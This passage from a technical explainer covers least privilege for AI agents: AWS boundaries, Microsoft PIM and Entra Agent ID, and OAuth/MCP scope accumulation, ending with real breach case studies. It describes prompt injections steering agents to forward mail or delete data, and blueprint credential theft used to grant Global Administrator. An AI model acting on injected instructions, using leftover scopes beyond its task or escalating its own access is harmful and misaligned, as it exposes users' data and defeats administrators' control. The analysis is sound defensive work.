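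AWS can also apply different rules to a person and an agent with the same permissions. It runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and one of them gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* explains that requests made through these servers carry a marker, which an administrator can use to let a developer delete files while preventing the developer's agent from doing so. The rule covers only requests made through those servers, so an agent that can also run AWS's command-line tool with the developer's credentials could still delete the files.

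In December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for agents, which previously often shared a role with other programs. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that one type of credential lasts at most an hour and another lasts 12 hours by default. A shorter lifetime leaves a thief less time to use a stolen credential but does not narrow its permissions. As KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out, an agent under a broad role can do everything that role allows, whatever identity the agent has.

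### When a generous boundary is harmless

Since a boundary grants nothing, a generous one does no harm while the granting policies stay narrow. If the sales agent's boundary allows queries to the customer database but its policies don't grant them, an attacker who takes over the agent can't run those queries without also finding a way to change a policy.

The argument fails if a team treats the boundary as the list of permissions an agent ought to have. AWS reassures customers that even the most permissive policy a developer could write "wouldn't be functional" beyond the boundary, but everything within the boundary would work. In María's example, Zhang's policy grants every IAM action, so only his boundary limits which ones he can use. That may be a sensible shortcut for an administrator with varied duties. If the company did the same for its sales agent, the agent would hold an unused permission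 to run the database query, which a prompt injection could exploit without changing any policy.

A session policy could still prevent this, but AWS doesn't require one. If the program that starts a session passes no policy, the session receives everything that the role's policies and boundary both allow. So if a company grants everything inside the boundary and never narrows its sessions, the active grant equals the ceiling. Default settings can make such breadth easy to overlook. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that until AWS narrowed its default role for agents in 2026, the role was broad enough for one compromised agent to expose every other agent on the same platform in the same account and region.

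## Just-in-time roles: access that must be activated before use

Once an AWS administrator grants a permission within a boundary, that permission is normally on all the time. Just-in-time access keeps an approved role switched off until its holder asks for it, then switches it on for a limited period. Microsoft's system for this is Privileged Identity Management (PIM). It is part of Microsoft Entra ID, the directory where organisations using Microsoft's cloud keep their accounts and roles.

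### Eligible and active roles

Microsoft lets administrators assign a role as either active or eligible. People with an active assignment can use the role without doing anything first, while those with an eligible assignment must activate it, which may require a second proof of identity, a written reason or someone's approval. Both types can be permanent or have start and end dates. An employee with a permanent eligible assignment can therefore ask for the role at any time, but has it only after activating it.

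Eligibility does not lower the permission ceiling. Microsoft explains that eligible and permanent holders receive the same access, and the only difference is that "some people don't need that access all the time".

Suppose Dana, an engineer, repairs her company's mail system about once a week. She is eligible for the Exchange Administrator role, which controls that system. Going by the instructions from Microsoft, she would activate it like this:

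1. Dana selects the role. She can limit it to fewer resources and choose how long she needs it, up to a maximum that an administrator has set.
2. She proves her identity with a second factor, such as a code on her phone. PIM asks for this only once per session.
3. She writes a reason for the request and can add a ticket number.
4. If the role requires approval, PIM notifies the approvers and leaves the role off until one of them agrees.
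5. PIM gives Dana an active assignment within seconds and records the activation in the audit log.
6. When the time runs out, PIM removes the assignment, also within seconds.

Dana may keep some access a little longer than that if an application has stored a record of her role. She also can't switch the role off during the first five minutes, even if she finishes sooner.

Only a Privileged Role Administrator or a Global Administrator, who controls the whole directory, can make Dana eligible for an Entra role. Privileged Role Administrators can also change the activation rules, so an attacker who takes over one of their accounts could hand out roles and remove the approval step.

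### Zero standing privilege

Just-in-time systems aim for what security engineers call zero standing privilege, which means that nobody has a sensitive role active except while using it. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a design with two tiers, eligibility and activation. To become eligible for a role, an employee typically needs approval from a line manager and the role's owner. Reviewers recheck the list of eligible people periodically, for example every 90 days. An eligible employee can then activate the role for a fixed period, such as 4, 8 or 12 hours. The company can require a colleague's approval for each activation or approve requests automatically.

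Okta says that an employee who passes the eligibility stage gains "the permanent right to activate the role", which supports critics of the term "zero". If every request succeeds, the employee can always obtain the role, and eligibility is a reserve like a Linux program's permitted set. BloodHound, a SpecterOps tool that maps how attackers could move between an organisation's accounts, includes eligibility as one of the routes. SpecterOps points out that an attacker who compromises an eligible user could activate the role or use an activation already in progress.

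Organisations rarely eliminate standing access entirely. Microsoft suggests keeping an emergency account with a permanently active Global Administrator role. Privileged Identity Management (PIM) also doesn't let the last active assignment of that role expire, so that administrators don't lock themselves out.

### What a stolen session gives an attacker

The value of activation is clearest when an attacker steals Dana's browser session, the data that shows she has already signed in. Suppose she needs the role for four hours a week.

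| How Dana holds the role | Hours per week the role is on | What the attacker must do when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently active | 168 | Nothing, because it is never off |
| Eligible, activates it herself | 4 | Submit a request with an invented reason, and pass the second-factor check if Dana has not already passed it in that session |
| Eligible, someone else approves | 4 | The same, and also get the approver's agreement |

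Four hours is about 2.4% of a 168-hour week. The real figure is probably higher, because attackers are more likely to capture a session during Dana's working hours, and four hours is 10% of a 40-hour work week.

Self-activation stops an attacker who only uses what the session can already reach. It does little against one who knows how to activate the role in PIM, especially since Dana may already have passed the second-factor check. An administrator can reduce this weakness by setting a stricter sign-in rule for activation. The attacker's activation request also leaves a log entry and can trigger a notification, whereas a permanently active role requires no request that anyone could notice.

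A separate approver can stop the attacker by checking with Dana through another channel. But an attacker who keeps control of the session can wait until Dana gets approval for her own work and use the role while she is using it.

### Can an agent be eligible for a role?

Until recently, whether Microsoft let an agent be eligible for a role depended on the kind of role. For Azure roles, which control servers, storage and other cloud resources, Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* still excluded applications and other program accounts from eligibility as late as May 2026 "because they can't perform the activation steps". For Entra roles, which control the directory and services such as mail, an administrator could select an agent's account and make the assignment either eligible or active. Microsoft wrote its activation instructions for a person who signs in,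 but software could submit the same request through an API.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends PIM's just-in-time access to AI agents. The same day, Chaudhary (2026), one of PIM's developers, explained in *PIM for AI agents* that companies can now convert agents' standing permissions into just-in-time access, and linked to the instructions for Azure roles. Agents can therefore hold eligible roles, and the old exclusion for Azure roles no longer seems to apply to them. Companies can also turn on a "PIM-only mode" that prevents administrators from creating standing assignments.

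### Which checks still work

If the company gives Dana's weekly repairs to an agent eligible for the same role, the time limit still works because PIM enforces it without the agent's cooperation. The audit log also still works, but the other steps lose much of their value.

A second factor is supposed to be something a thief would have to steal separately, such as Dana's phone. An agent has no phone. The company could give the agent's software a program that generates codes, but an attacker who broke into that software would get both factors.

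The written reason is weaker still, because a language model can write a fluent justification for any request. If a prompt injection tells the agent to forward the finance director's mail, the agent may copy the attacker's cover story into the reason box. Investigators can use the text afterwards, but it is poor evidence that the request is legitimate.

In principle, a person can still approve each request, but an agent can make far more requests than Dana. If it makes 300 a day and a colleague spends one minute on each, the checks take five hours. Approvers are then likely to agree without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Frequent requests also weaken the time limit. If PIM's five-minute minimum applies to agents, an agent that needs a role for ten seconds every five minutes will have it all day.

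A better check relies on a fact that the agent didn't supply. PIM's custom extensions, which Microsoft (2026) listed as generally available in early December, let a company run its own test during activation. Chaudhary's examples are checks for a valid ticket number or code commit, which can determine whether PIM approves a request automatically or sends it to a person. The company's software could check that Dana opened a ticket about the mail system and that the ticket is still open. The check fails if the agent can open tickets itself, or if the help desk creates a ticket from every incoming email, because an attacker could then create a supporting ticket by sending an email.

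Microsoft has also added a feature that recommends the least privileged role for a stated task. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) describes another preview, Dynamic Permissions, which gives agents access for an approved task and can reduce or remove it when the task ends or changes. Both depend on an accurate description of the task. If the agent writes that description, an attacker who controls the agent can choose a task that justifies the role they want.

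### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

An agent needs its own account before PIM can activate a role for it. Microsoft Entra Agent ID provides these accounts, called agent identities. It is generally available, though several features around it are still in preview. A developer creates an agent identity from an agent identity blueprint, a template that also stores the credentials. Each organisation that uses the blueprint has a local account for it, called the blueprint principal, which creates the agent identities there. An agent can also have a separate user account, for example if it needs a mailbox.

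To access a resource, the agent's software signs in with the blueprint's credential and receives an exchange token for one agent identity. It then trades that token for a short-lived access token for the resource.

Permissions can come directly from an administrator or through the blueprint. For inheritance, the blueprint must allow a permission to pass down, and an administrator in the organisation must also consent to it. In set notation,

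agent's permissions = granted directly ∪ (allowed by the blueprint ∩ consented to)

Like an AWS permissions boundary, the blueprint's list limits what agents can inherit but grants nothing. If a developer sets it to allow everything for a service, the agents inherit whatever permissions administrators consent to for that service. Compass Security, which tested the system in 2026, found that an agent identity's own record does not show inherited permissions. A reviewer who looks only at that record will underestimate what the agent can do.

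Microsoft also sets its own ceiling. Agents can't hold the Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator roles, or any role a customer has defined. They can hold Exchange Administrator, so the company can give its agent Dana's role. Microsoft expects the list of permitted roles to change, so Microsoft, as well as the customer, can raise the ceiling.

Activation applies to an identity, which several agents may share. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, the agents in a project share an identity until a developer publishes them, as Microsoft explains. If someone activates a role for that identity, every unpublished agent in the project can use it.

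### Sponsors and access packages

Each agent identity must have at least one human sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether it should keep its access. Microsoft separates sponsors from owners, who manage the agent's credentials and settings. A sponsor can disable an agent through a web portal, but in Compass Security's tests the only change a sponsor could make was to add more sponsors. If the sponsor leaves the company, their manager automatically becomes the sponsor, even though the manager may know nothing about the agent.

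Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* says that permissions administrators grant directly to agents last indefinitely and skip the approval process. It recommends access packages instead, which bundle permissions with rules for approval and expiry. The agent or its sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one. A package can require up to three stages of approval. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the rules permit it. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

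This is a sensible default because a forgotten agent loses its permissions. But an access package lasts for a set period whether or not the agent is working, so a package that makes the Exchange Administrator role active for 30 days gives the agent standing access for that whole time. Microsoft recommends PIM for individual tasks that need elevated permissions, and access packages for the resources a job requires.

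### One credential for many agents

The blueprint stores the credentials for every agent identity made from it. Compass Security found no way to add a credential to an individual agent identity, and concluded that someone who steals a blueprint's credential may be able to act as all of its agents.

To demonstrate the danger, the firm acted as an attacker who had compromised a blueprint owner's account. The attacker added a new secret to the blueprint, valid for a year, and used it to get an access token for one of the agents. The token lasted about ten minutes. That agent had permission to assign Entra roles, so the attacker used the token to make the owner's account a Global Administrator. Microsoft doesn't let agents hold that role, but this agent could give it to a person. The role assignment had no expiry date, so it would outlast the token.

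Microsoft blocks some dangerous permissions for agents. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, and Microsoft blocked 97. The 944 it allowed included the permission to assign roles and a permission to update applications, which has much the same effect as one of the blocked permissions.

The AI Administrator role may offer another route. Compass Security found that its holders can add credentials to blueprints, and Microsoft allows agents to hold it. If the role works the same way for agents as for people, an agent that holds it could take over other agents.

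### Authority moves to the issuer

A system that activates permissions for others must itself be able to grant all of those permissions, so PIM needs standing access. For Azure resources, its own account holds the User Access Administrator role, which lets it assign roles to others. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot access to Azure resources denied in Privileged Identity Management* explains that if someone accidentally removes that role, even the owner of a resource can no longer make people eligible through PIM.

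Suppose an issuer can activate roles for n agents with the ceilings C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. The issuer's effective authority then includes at least

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

The issuer of just-in-time roles can grant all of this access at any hour, even if each agent has no active grants most of the time. Just-in-time access therefore reduces what an attacker can get by taking over an agent, but an attacker who takes over the issuer gets all the access it can grant.

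There are good reasons to accept relying on a single issuer. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID's New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* reports a review of customer environments by the security company Silverfort. Just over half of the organisations used agent identities, and around half of those had 100 or more. If each of 100 agents kept its own long-lived secret, administrators would have to protect and replace all 100. They can watch a single issuer more closely and use it to cut off any agent. The issuer can also be a simple program that applies fixed rules and never reads an email. It needs no language model, so prompt injection wouldn't work on it. Linux programmers use the same reasoning when they move a privilege out of an exposed process and into a small one.

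The case against concentration is that mistakes in the issuer affect everyone. Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator to manage agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) describes how accounts with only that role could take over accounts unrelated to agents. Holders could make themselves the owner of another program's account and then add their own credentials, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In the same review, 99% of organisations had at least one highly privileged program account, so an attacker would nearly always have found a valuable target. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft fixed it by 9 April.

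A blueprint can also serve several organisations. If a software vendor's blueprint credential leaks, the thief can use it in the directory of every customer that has accepted the blueprint. Compass Security showed that the thief can also create new agents there, which inherit the permissions the customer consented to. Microsoft requires a sponsor for each new agent, but Compass Security met this requirement by entering the account name of an employee at the target organisation.

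Some controls on agents don't cover the blueprint that creates them. Administrators can use Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, to block agents that show signs of compromise, but Microsoft notes that these rules don't apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create agents. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, adds that administrators can't revoke a blueprint principal's power to create agents without disabling or removing the principal itself. Microsoft does limit each blueprint principal to creating 250 agent identities.

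On balance, concentration is worth it if the issuer is simpler and better guarded than the agents and does not cover too many of them. Bertram recommends a separate blueprint for each group of agents that an organisation would trust equally, so that a leaked credential exposes only that group. He also advises removing standing credentials from blueprints.

Agents must also have no access to the blueprint's credential. Microsoft offers a "sidecar", a helper process that obtains tokens for the agent. If the mail agent could instead read the credential from its own files, a prompt injection could make it request tokens for every other agent under that blueprint. Token expiry would offer little protection because the agent could keep requesting new tokens.

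## OAuth and the Model Context Protocol: permissions added during a task

Microsoft's just-in-time roles come from an organisation's administrators. When an agent works in someone's own accounts, that person usually grants access through a standard called OAuth. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth and lets an agent request more permissions partway through a task. Under the version of 28 July 2026, the agent's software should repeat its earlier requests whenever it makes a new one, so the agent's access tends to grow from task to task.

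### How OAuth grants access

Without OAuth, a person who wanted a program to read their mail might have to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a four-party process in which the program receives a separate credential instead.

- The user, or resource owner, controls the data.
- The client is the program that wants access, such as an agent's software.
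- The resource server holds the data. A mail service is one example.
- The authorization server obtains the user's approval and issues credentials to the client.

Suppose Maya wants an agent to summarise her messages. The client opens a page from the authorization server in her browser and requests mail:read. This is a scope, a named permission attached to a credential. Maya signs in, sees the requested permission and approves it. The authorization server then issues an access token, which carries the scope and expires after a set time. The client sends the token with every request, and the mail service checks it before returning any messages.

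The scopes on the current access token are the agent's active grants. The scopes Maya has approved serve as its permission ceiling, because the client can't get a token with any other scope without going back to the authorization server. This ceiling is much easier to raise than an AWS permissions boundary, because Maya only has to approve another request, while an AWS administrator has to edit a policy.

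### Refresh tokens keep consent alive

The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens when old ones expire, so Maya does not have to sign in again each time.

A post on an IETF mailing list, *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, quotes the OAuth 2.0 rules for refreshing an access token. The client may request some or all of the scopes the user originally granted, but no others. If it lists no scopes, it receives all of them. According to *Refreshing Access Tokens*, a guide for developers, clients typically leave the list out. When they do, each refresh activates everything Maya has consented to, so the active grant equals the ceiling.

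Suppose the agent finishes Maya's summary at ten in the morning and its access token expires at eleven. At midnight the client can still exchange its refresh token for a new access token with the same scope, even if Maya is away and the agent has no task. WorkOS's *MCP: Scope step-up is not authentication step-up* (2026) points out that an agent's connection can last for days this way while the sign-in behind it gets older.

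### Step-up in MCP

An MCP server offers tools, such as one that sends a message, and an MCP client inside the agent's software calls them. In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the resource server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 servers.

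Step-up means asking for further scopes after a server refuses a request for lack of permission. MCP added it in November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog describes the change as "incremental scope consent". Under the Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026, it works as follows.

1. The client calls a tool with a token that lacks a scope the tool requires.
2. The server refuses with the error insufficient_scope and lists the scopes the operation needs. It should list them all at once, so that the user does not have to go through several rounds of approval for one action.
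3. The client combines those scopes with the ones it has requested before and starts a new authorization for the whole set. A refresh would not be enough, because refreshing can't add scopes.
4. The authorization server issues a new token, after interacting with the user "if necessary".
5. The client retries the original request. If it still fails after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

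The words "if necessary" let each authorization server decide whether a person sees the request. Clients that act on their own behalf, with no user, may also request additional scopes. In that case, the authorization server's rules are the only check on whether the agent gets the new scope.

MCP servers also have considerable influence over what a user is asked to approve, because the client must treat the scopes listed in a server's refusal as the ones the operation requires. The protocol's security guidance lets a server list only the scopes for the current operation, add related scopes that are often useful with them, or add scopes the client is likely to need soon. It also lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake. A developer adding scopes that the guidance allows could easily start bundling unrelated ones without noticing.

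Even with step-up, an MCP server has no standard way to require proof that the user is still present. OAuth has an extension for this, but MCP has not adopted it. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier.

None of this applies to MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the client directly. They should read credentials from their environment instead, so all the access those credentials grant is available from the start.

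### When the first refusal names no scopes

A client that connects for the first time has no token, so the server refuses its request and should name the scopes it needs. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on a published list called scopes_supported.

MCP's designers intended this list to contain only the scopes for basic functions. If the developer of Maya's mail server lists every scope the server recognises, the agent may request permission to send and delete mail before it has summarised one message. Once Maya approves, the agent never needs to step up, because it already has every scope the server's tools require.

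The Model Context Protocol's guidance justifies the fallback by saying that a general-purpose client lacks the information to select the scopes it needs from an unfamiliar server. Requesting all of them lets the authorization server and the user choose. This is reasonable if the authorization server lets users approve some scopes and decline others, but Maya may not know which scopes are needed either. The guidance also warns that users abandon consent screens with too many scopes. It describes an attacker who steals a token that has broad access because a server published every scope and the client requested them all.

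### A client that kept losing its permissions

Until 2026, the MCP specification didn't make clear whether a client should add new scopes to its old ones or replace the old ones. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of step-up by WunderGraph, a software company, using an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit.

On WunderGraph's server, the tool for listing employees required the scope employees:read, and the tool for updating an employee's mood required employees:write. The client connected with employees:read and listed the employees. When it then tried to update a mood, the browser kept opening for authorization.

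1. The client called the update tool with a token that carried only employees:read.
2. The server refused and named employees:write.
3. The client requested employees:write, overwriting its record of the earlier scope.
4. The new token allowed writing but no longer allowed reading.
5. The next request that needed employees:read failed, so the client requested that scope and lost employees:write.

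The cause was one line of code that replaced the existing scopes with the new one instead of merging them. Soormally did not blame only the kit, because under the specification then in force, servers were expected to repeat a client's existing scopes in each refusal, and a client that relied on this could safely replace its list. WunderGraph's server named only the missing scope, in line with an older OAuth standard.

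Soormally argued for keeping the server's behaviour unchanged and having clients keep track of their scopes. A server can determine which scopes each operation requires, but to repeat the scopes a client already has, it must inspect the client's token and mix those earlier grants into a description of the operation. WunderGraph added a setting that makes the server repeat existing scopes for clients that don't track them, and proposed that the specification instruct clients to combine their existing scopes with the newly required ones.

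The July 2026 version adopted that approach. It suits MCP's wider move to a stateless design, in which servers no longer keep a session for each client (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Supporting code was already in progress in March, when SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed a server feature that compares a token's scopes with a tool's requirements before the tool runs, alongside a separate change to make clients accumulate scopes.

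### Four tasks with one token

Write R₀ for the scopes a client requests when it first connects and Sₖ for those the server names in its k-th refusal after that. Under the new rule, the client's request after that refusal is

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∪ Sₖ

and so, after n refusals,

Rₙ = R₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

A union can add scopes but never remove one. Suppose Maya gives her agent one task a day, always through the same MCP server for her office software, and approves every request.

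| Task | Scope the server names | Scopes on the token afterwards | Scopes the task does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: summarise the morning's messages | mail:read | mail:read | none |
| Tuesday: reply to a customer's message | mail:send | mail:read, mail:send | none |
| Wednesday: book the meeting a customer proposed by email | calendar:write | mail:read, mail:send, calendar:write | mail:send |
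| Thursday: find and delete old newsletters | mail:delete | mail:read, mail:send, calendar:write, mail:delete | mail:send, calendar:write |

On Friday Maya asks for another summary. The task needs only mail:read, as it did on Monday, but the token now carries all four scopes. If a prompt injection in a stranger's message leads the agent to try to forward the mailbox and delete the originals, the server will accept both actions. On Monday it would have refused them, and Maya might have seen a request to approve sending.

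Each step-up therefore raises the ceiling and immediately activates every permission under it. The specification's authorization page includes a procedure for adding scopes but none for giving them up when a task ends. Each token applies to a single MCP server, so scopes accumulate separately on each server, but an agent connected to ten servers can still use all ten tokens in the same task.

A smaller problem with the wording is that the client combines the new scopes with those it previously requested, including any that Maya refused. If she had declined mail:delete on Thursday, a client that followed this step literally would ask for it again at the next step-up. Elsewhere, the same page refers to scopes "previously granted", which would exclude mail:delete. The security guidance advises clients to remember recent refusals, though mainly to prevent repeated requests.

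### Whether scopes should accumulate

The rule prevents WunderGraph's loop and spares users from approving the same scope repeatedly, which has some security value because it reduces approval fatigue. The rule also lets servers name exactly what an operation requires. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that agents may work for long periods and find midway that they need more access. Keeping earlier scopes lets such work continue, and refresh tokens let it continue after the user has left.

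The main objection is that users can grant more access than they realize. tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Acquired Across Chained Tool Calls* (2026) describes a user who remembers approving one thing, while the logs record that the agent can read and change half the account. That access grew as developers connected more tools, and nobody chose the total. Maya's case is slightly better if Thursday's consent screen lists all four scopes, because she can see the total. But she has approved three of them before and has little reason to reconsider them while waiting for the agent to delete some newsletters.

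Accumulated scopes also make a stolen token more useful, and attackers do steal OAuth tokens. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a thief with a broad token can use high-risk tools without triggering another request for permission, and revoking the token disrupts everything that depends on it. If Maya can withdraw mail:delete only by revoking the whole token, doing so also stops the morning summaries.

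The argument from loops only justifies keeping scopes until a task ends. WunderGraph's client failed because it discarded a permission it still needed. A client that kept every scope until the task was finished and then started afresh would not loop either. In Maya's week, accumulation takes four approvals. Starting afresh each day takes eight if the client learns which scopes it needs from refused requests, because on three of the days it has to request mail:read first and then another scope. It would take five if the client could work out each task's scopes in advance. That one extra approval a week seems worth it to ensure that Friday's token can only read mail.

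The specification recommends accumulating permissions but doesn't require it, so a client's developers may choose to start afresh. Under Cloudflare's rule, by contrast, a task's authority can only shrink.

### OWASP's entry on scope creep

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists scope creep among its risks for MCP. Its entry, *MCP02:2025*, says scope creep occurs when temporary or narrow permissions expand over time until an agent holds broad or administrative ones. The expansion may be deliberate, for convenience, or accidental, as settings change.

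In one of OWASP's invented scenarios, a developer gives an agent permission to write to a code repository for a temporary test and doesn't revoke it afterward. Later an outsider submits a malicious change, the agent merges it automatically, and the company's systems deploy it. Because the agent still has the permission from the test, the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential or raise the agent's permissions.

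In another scenario, an attacker raises the agent's permission ceiling. The attacker finds the agent's long-lived token in a log and uses it to grant the agent more scopes through an exposed internal service. The agent then creates new accounts and sends data outside the company. Removing unused permissions would not prevent this, since the attacker adds new ones. The company has to make sure that nobody can use the agent's own credentials to change the agent's permissions.

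OWASP recommends time-limited scopes, approval for higher-risk actions, a separate identity for each agent, and automatic alerts when permissions grow. It also asks companies to revalidate access for long-running or recurring tasks. Revalidation matters because Maya's token could expire every hour and be renewed each time with all four scopes.

The scenarios illustrate how scope creep could cause harm, but OWASP gives no figures on how often it does. Most of the scenarios involve people changing settings by hand. Under MCP's accumulation rule, permissions can expand in the same way even when every component works correctly and the user approves each step.

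### Refreshing with fewer scopes

OAuth already lets a client request an access token with fewer scopes than the user approved. On Friday, Maya's client could use its refresh token to request one with only mail:read. Her consent would still cover four scopes, but the other three would be inactive.

MCP's rules on refresh tokens cover how clients request and protect them but don't direct clients to ask for fewer scopes when refreshing. Some authorization servers would ignore such a request anyway. In *fix: requested scope ignored in refresh flow*, james-d-elliott reported that a library from Ory, an identity software maker, always reissued the original scopes, and proposed a correction.

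Developers also disagree about whether narrowing an access token should narrow the refresh token. Under the standard, the refresh token keeps its original scopes, so the client can later return to the full set. Mamoru (2024), writing on the IETF mailing list, noted that in the identity company Curity's implementation, once a client has asked for fewer scopes, later tokens stay reduced. Another participant replied that the standard is clear, whatever one vendor does. For an agent that has finished a task, Curity's version has the advantage of lowering the permission ceiling, but the agent needs a new approval the next time it needs a dropped scope.

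*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an extension that would make the standard arrangement easier to use by having authorization servers report when a refresh token covers more than the access token issued with it. A client could then start with mail:read and activate mail:send when needed, without a new authorization.

This would give OAuth an explicit ceiling and a smaller active grant, but it would also create a reserve like a Linux program's permitted set. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent call the sending tool on Friday. The server refuses, so the client automatically refreshes its token with mail:send added and tries again. The message goes out without Maya seeing anything. Narrow tokens protect her only if something outside the agent decides when to widen them. For example, a separate program could hold the refresh token and ask Maya before activating any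 scope that Friday's task doesn't obviously need.

### Token exchange and rich authorization requests

In token exchange, a program presents one token to an authorization server and receives another, which can have fewer scopes or work with a different service. An agent's main program could hold Maya's broad token and give each helper a narrow one, so that the helper that reads strangers' messages couldn't send messages.

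MCP's best-supported use of token exchange is to set up employees' access through their company, not to add permissions during a task. Its enterprise-managed authorization extension lets a client obtain access through the company's identity provider, the system that signs in its staff. The proposal for the extension aims to save employees from connecting each service by hand and to give administrators control over which servers employees use. Anthropic explains that an administrator authorises a connection once, and employees then inherit it through their groups. *Zero-Touch OAuth* (2026) reports support in at least one widely used code editor, VS Code 1.123.

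The extension lets the company, rather than each employee, raise the ceiling. An administrator may choose scopes more carefully than someone in a hurry to finish a task. But the employee may never see a consent screen, and the access lasts as long as they stay in the group unless the company sets a shorter limit.

The scope mail:send lets an agent write to anyone. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) introduced a field called authorization_details, in which a client can describe the access it wants more precisely. Maya's agent could have used this field on Tuesday to request permission to send one reply to one customer. Even if that permission had stayed active until Friday, an attacker could not have used it to forward the mailbox elsewhere.

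For this to work, the client has to know which details a service understands, and the server has to enforce them. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a common way for clients to learn the available types and to recover when a server rejects a request because it lacks detail, which the standard does not provide. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* does not include token exchange or rich authorization requests in its list of standards behind the core specification. MCP's authorization interest group has both on its agenda, but for now developers who want them have to arrange support between particular clients and servers.

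Not every client supports step-up. In February 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), that the only way to approve a missing scope was to log out and go through consent again. A server developer whose users face this has a strong incentive to request every scope at the start. The Model Context Protocol's Inspector, a tool for testing servers, does handle step-up during a session. It also has a setting that discards all tokens after each run, a crude but effective way to give scopes back.

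Discarding tokens at the right moment is harder for an ordinary agent, because OAuth doesn't record which task a token is for. *OAuth Mission* (2026), another IETF draft, proposes adding a record of the approved task, which every token issued for that task would refer to. An authorization server could then stop renewing Maya's sending permission once Tuesday's reply was finished, although a person or program would still have to notify the server that the task was over.

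## Incidents in which unused access did harm

An agent that keeps a permission after its task ends may never misuse it. When leftover access does cause harm, it does so in one of three ways.

- Theft of a credential: an attacker gets hold of a password, token or key and uses it directly. The program or agent that normally uses it takes no part.
- Manipulation of the agent: the attacker never holds the credential but gets the agent to use it, usually through prompt injection.
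- The agent's own choice: there is no attacker. The agent takes a step its user did not want while trying to finish a task.

Surplus permissions are so common that finding one after an incident is little evidence that the harm depended on it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

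In each of the four incidents below, the harm began with a permission that was already active. The incidents are direct evidence that standing access is dangerous, but weaker evidence about dormant permissions. The lack of cases that began with a dormant permission may partly reflect which incidents become public, since an attacker who fails to activate a permission does no damage with it, and the company has little reason to publish an account.

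### Microsoft's leftover test application

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team detected an intrusion into the company's systems. Microsoft (2024) attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers first guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, a directory separate from Microsoft's production systems. They tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, which avoided triggering a lockout. The account they got into did not require a second factor.

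From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to consent to them. They then used the test application to grant the new applications a role with access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and collected mail from corporate accounts.

*Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) quotes Microsoft's later finding that the attackers were using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, access to other systems. They reached some of the company's source code, but Microsoft had found no evidence that they had compromised customer-facing systems.

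The attack depended on two permissions. One was the test application's power to grant roles. *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, concludes that the application must have been able to assign permissions to other applications. Andy Robbins, who co-created the BloodHound mapping tool, told the news site The Stack that the attackers appeared to have used it to "grant themselves" the mailbox role. Microsoft writes only of "elevated access", so the exact permission is an inference, though a strong one given what the application did. The permission was active, but probably no current work needed it, since the application was left over from old tests.

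The other permission was access to the mailboxes, which the attackers' applications lacked until the attackers granted it. This is the closest any of the four incidents comes to a dormant permission, though it was not strictly dormant because nobody at Microsoft had approved anything for applications the attackers had just created. The attackers could reach the mailboxes because the test application, like an issuer of just-in-time roles, had effective authority over every role it could grant.

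A second factor on the test account would probably have stopped the attack at the start, and Microsoft says its current policies would require one. Deleting the test application after the tests, or limiting the roles it could grant, would have stopped the next step. The AWS rule that let María's colleague Zhang create users only within a fixed boundary is a similar limit.

An additional approval step would have helped only if the attackers couldn't create or control the approver. The attack already involved one approval step, in which a user had to consent to the new applications, and the attackers got past it by creating that user.

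Microsoft advised other organisations to look most closely at powerful accounts and applications that nobody recognises or uses any more. For applications that need to read mail, it recommended granting access only to particular mailboxes.

### Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent

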